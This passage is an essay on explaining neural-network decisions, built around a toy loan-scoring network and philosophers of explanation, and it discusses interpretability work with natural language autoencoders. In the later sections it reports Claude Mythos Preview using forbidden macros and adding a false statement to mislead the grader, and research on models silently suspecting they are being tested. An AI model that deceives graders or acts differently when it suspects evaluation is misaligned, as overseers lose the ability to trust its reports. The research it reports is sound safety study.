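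Suzen's solution is to avoid explainers and only put questions to the network itself. An engineer varies one input and records the score each time. For the refused applicant's savings, in thousands of euros, the results are:

| Savings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

There is no second model to explain here, but this network has only three inputs. If it had 20 and the engineer tried 11 values of each, varying one input at a time would take 220 runs, while trying every combination would take more than 600 billion billion. Somebody would have to choose which runs to make and then summarise the results, and a summary that covered cases nobody ran would be a second model to explain.

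The worry about explainers is also weaker for SHAP, which is a formula that an engineer can explain in full. It is more serious when the explainer is itself a large neural network, such as a natural language autoencoder, because nobody can fully explain how it turns a language model's activations into English.

People rely on many instruments they can't explain. A nurse who doesn't know how a digital thermometer works can trust it if its readings have matched those of other thermometers. Perhaps a good test record is also enough to justify trusting an explainer. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) adds that when the explanation is a simplified model, the user needs to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its reliability is uncertain.

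Natural language autoencoders have a built-in test, the reconstruction score, which measures how well a second network can rebuild the activations from the text. Researchers can calculate it without understanding either network, but a false text can still score well. To test whether reconstruction could expose false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from the texts one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results varied so much that the team considers this only a weak check on any single claim.

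The researchers therefore used other methods to confirm what the texts suggested. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a simple sum with a software tool that someone had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. Using a separate technique that estimates how much each feature inside the model affects an answer, the researchers also found that an earlier calculation had outweighed the tool's result. Since the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, their agreement is better evidence than a high reconstruction score.

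Some claims are harder to check because nobody can observe the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude ever suspected it was being tested without saying so, so they changed things that should make suspicion more or less likely. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic, signs of suspicion in the autoencoder's texts became rarer or stayed level in every test. This supports using the autoencoder to judge whether suspicion rises or falls, but not how common it is. In one test, it detected suspicion less often than Claude had openly expressed it.

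To decide whether a text showed suspicion, they used yet another language model. To check that model, two of the researchers read 186 of the texts themselves and agreed with it 97 percent of the time. So the series of models checking models was short and ended with two people reading English sentences. They could tell whether a text referred to a test, but not whether Claude had suspected one.

Testing an explainer can replace explaining how it works when its claims lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Testing works less well for unusual cases. If a bank has tested its explainer only on people with steady salaries, the results may not apply to a self-employed applicant, and knowing how the explainer works would help an engineer judge whether they apply.

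### What supports an explanation

The bank can rerun the network without the missed payment to show that the payment lowered the score. The applicant can ask how the bank knows it reran the same network, and then how it knows its version log is correct.

Sometimes the evidence for an explanation is the thing it explains. Lipton describes finding a disembowelled teddy bear and concluding that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behaviour explains the mess, and the mess is the only direct evidence of the behaviour. Similarly, astronomers explain the reddened light of a galaxy by its movement away from us, and the reddening is an essential part of their evidence that it is moving. Lipton calls such explanations self-evidencing and considers the circularity harmless. The mess supports the belief that Rex misbehaved, but it doesn't explain his misbehaviour.

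But a harmless circle can still be weak evidence. If the house had two dogs, the torn bear would fit either of them. Similarly, the refused applicant's score and attributions fit the bank's network with or without the unit h3. Testing a case with more than 6,000 euros in savings could distinguish the two versions.

In practice, the demand for evidence can end when someone independent can repeat the check and get the same result. The applicant usually can't do this because the network is on the bank's computers, so they have to rely on a regulator, a court or an auditor, but they no longer depend only on the bank's word.

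### Explaining the explanation

The term "missed payment" seems clear until someone asks whether a payment three days late counts. If the bank adds that it counts any payment more than 30 days late, a stubborn reader could still ask what it means by "day".

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a shopkeeper who gets a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer labelled "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart and counts to five. Wittgenstein then asks how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the word "five". He replies that he assumes the shopkeeper just acts this way, and adds, "Explanations come to an end somewhere." Later he suggests that an explanation serves to prevent a misunderstanding that would otherwise happen, not every misunderstanding someone could imagine. By that standard, the bank should define "missed payment", because people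 interpret it differently, but it doesn't need to define "day".

The bank can't use Wittgenstein's remark to justify saying of its network, "That is just what it does." The shopkeeper's explanation can end where it does because other people use the words in the same way. Applicants and bankers share no such practice with the toy network, which is alone in treating 10,000 euros of income as cancelling a missed payment.

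Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give a more exact account of explaining an explanation. They call this interpretation, and define it as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. In their view, a complete list of a network's weights, inputs and operations already explains its output. Adding detail may make an explanation harder to follow, but it is still an explanation. Whether anyone understands it is a separate matter, which depends partly on the reader.

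One way to interpret an explanation is to restrict it to fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to remove the minus sign from any number. For someone who cares only about positive numbers, the rule becomes "the output equals the input". Another way is to replace the explanation with a simpler approximation, as LIME does.

The refused loan can go through two interpretations:

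1. The score is max(0, I − M) + max(0, S − 2M) − 2·max(0, S − 6).
2. For someone with an income of 30,000 euros and one missed payment, the score is 2 with savings of up to 2,000 euros. Each further thousand adds a point until savings reach 6,000 euros, and each thousand after that takes a point away.
3. With savings of between 4,000 and 8,000 euros, you would have got the loan.

Each version covers less than the one before and follows from it exactly, so anyone with the earlier version can check the later one. On this account, the series of explanations has a direction and can end once the reader understands one, because there is then no reason to interpret it further. The explanation also doesn't have to go down to the computer's circuits. Erasmus and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of science the idea of "bottoming out", which is that researchers usually stop describing a mechanism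 at a level their field regards as unproblematic. For a network, that level would normally be its layers and units.

Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that networks are always explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced the output, known or unknown. If an explanation is a true description that somebody can give, he thinks the claim is false, for three main reasons:

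- Even with all the weights in view, nobody can make sense of how they relate to the original inputs.
- Many different settings of the weights predict equally well, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output.
- One of the accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues use requires general laws, whereas a network's weights are particular facts about one device.

Erasmus and colleagues could accept the first point, since they agree that people often fail to understand the full list. The second point depends on who is explaining. If the bank swapped the positions of h1 and h2, every score would stay the same, so an outsider who saw only scores could never detect the swap, but the bank can read the weights. The third point may well be right about laws of nature, but the applicant is asking about one network and doesn't need a law that covers others.

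Páez proposes, more usefully, that researchers stop trying to define "explanation" and aim for understanding, which people show by using what they have learned. Someone who understands a network can say what would happen if the inputs were different. Páez had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that a simplified model can give people this ability without being entirely true.

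A bank can stop interpreting when readers predict new decisions correctly, which it can test. Páez cites a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that suggests a single counterfactual is not enough. People who saw only counterfactuals did no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the factor that had decided a case or predicting the system's advice in a new one. People who saw rules got better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice.

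The result of a prediction test also depends on which cases it includes. A reader who believes that more savings are always better will predict every decision correctly if no case has savings above 8,000 euros.

### Whether people do any better

Sarkar points out that people can't observe the activations of their own neurons and do many things without conscious thought. They still explain themselves well enough for most purposes. If an employee says they were late because their bus was cancelled, their manager doesn't also need an account of their brain activity.

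John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that machines in human posts should normally meet the same standard as the people they replace. He imagines a council that votes to ban tall buildings. Residents would learn much more from hearing that the council wants to protect nearby recreation areas than from seeing scans of its members' brains. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, or their functional equivalents in a machine, is often enough for judging a decision. The explanation has to be short enough to grasp and accurate enough to predict what the decision-maker would do in other cases, but it doesn't have to match the decision-maker's inner workings.

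One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The description "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it is enough to show that the program has no good reason for its answers. A similar description of the toy network, "It takes savings as a good sign," wrongly predicts a loan for the person with 9,000 euros saved, so it fails Zerilli's own test unless it includes the limit.

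Zerilli wants a network's explanations to predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs, although he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do this. He also accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example to repair a fault or make sense of a strange correlation. A system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma recover unusually well. Treating them less urgently for that reason would be dangerous, since they probably recover well because doctors treat them more aggressively.

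Zerilli argues, in part, that networks trained on labelled examples are too simple to have deceptive motives, so their "reasons" may be a better guide than a person's. This seems safe for the toy network but much less safe for recent language models, which have also had other kinds of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The autoencoder's texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. An employer that screens applications with such a model can't simply assume that it acts in good faith.

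In a 2022 article, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should, in some situations, be held to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers. They also discuss the implications for automated transport.

The refused loan offers some support for their conclusion. A loan officer with an odd prejudice against savers affects only their own customers, but a network with the same flaw affects everyone who applies to the bank. People also have some idea of how other people go wrong, such as through tiredness or favouritism, but they would hardly think to look for a penalty that starts at exactly 6,000 euros. And the bank can rerun its network with any facts it likes, but it can't make a loan officer forget an application and decide it again with different savings.

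Given the last difference, both sides may be partly right. Brain scans would be expensive and tell residents almost nothing, so Zerilli's council doesn't have to produce them. A list of weights is often just as unhelpful. But rerunning a network is cheap and informative, so it is reasonable to expect this of a bank, even though nobody could expect it of a person. This standard would be stricter than the one for people, but it would require more testing rather than a deeper description of the network's insides.

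### Three places to stop

Since causes always have further causes, a bank needs some rule for when it has explained enough. Three rules are plausible:

| Stop when | For the refused loan | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The person can act | Savings of between 4,000 and 8,000 euros would have been enough | Whether the recorded facts are right, and why missed payments count |
| The person can contest the decision | The three facts, where each came from, and the repayment records behind the rule | How training turned those records into these weights |
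| The answer is a choice that someone must answer for | The managers who set the threshold at 4 and put the network into use | Why the network penalises large savings, which nobody chose |

Ending the explanation once the person knows how to act suits an applicant who accepts the decision and wants a loan next year, but it is a poor rule for people who can do nothing useful. A person with incurable kidney disease who loses a place on a transplant list because of a network's prediction may be unable to change any of the inputs, and the rule would leave them with no explanation. The rule also lets a bank give sound advice on saving to someone whose record is wrong, who may then spend a year saving when a phone call to correct the record would have been enough.

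A person who wants to contest a decision may need only one line of the record, or may need evidence about thousands of borrowers and an expert to interpret it. Mittelstadt and colleagues want explanations to be interactive. The bank could then start with a short letter, add detail when asked, and stop when the applicant stopped asking. But people also stop asking because they are tired, or because a polite letter has persuaded them that there is nothing to find, so their silence is weak evidence that they have what they need.

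Under the rule about choices, the bank cannot end its explanation with "The network learned it from the data." That may be the true cause, but managers decided to use those data and to let the network refuse people. The applicant can ask them for their reasons and judge whether those reasons are good. When a supplier trained the network and the bank only bought the scores, each may refer the applicant to the other, so the rule works only if one of them has a duty to answer.

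Even then, the managers may be unable to explain the penalty on large savings, because no one decided on it, but they can still decide whether to keep it. They could remove h3, test both versions of the network on the repayment records of past borrowers, and drop the penalty if the network predicts just as well without it. The bank would then stop refusing people because of the penalty, even if nobody had found out why training produced it.
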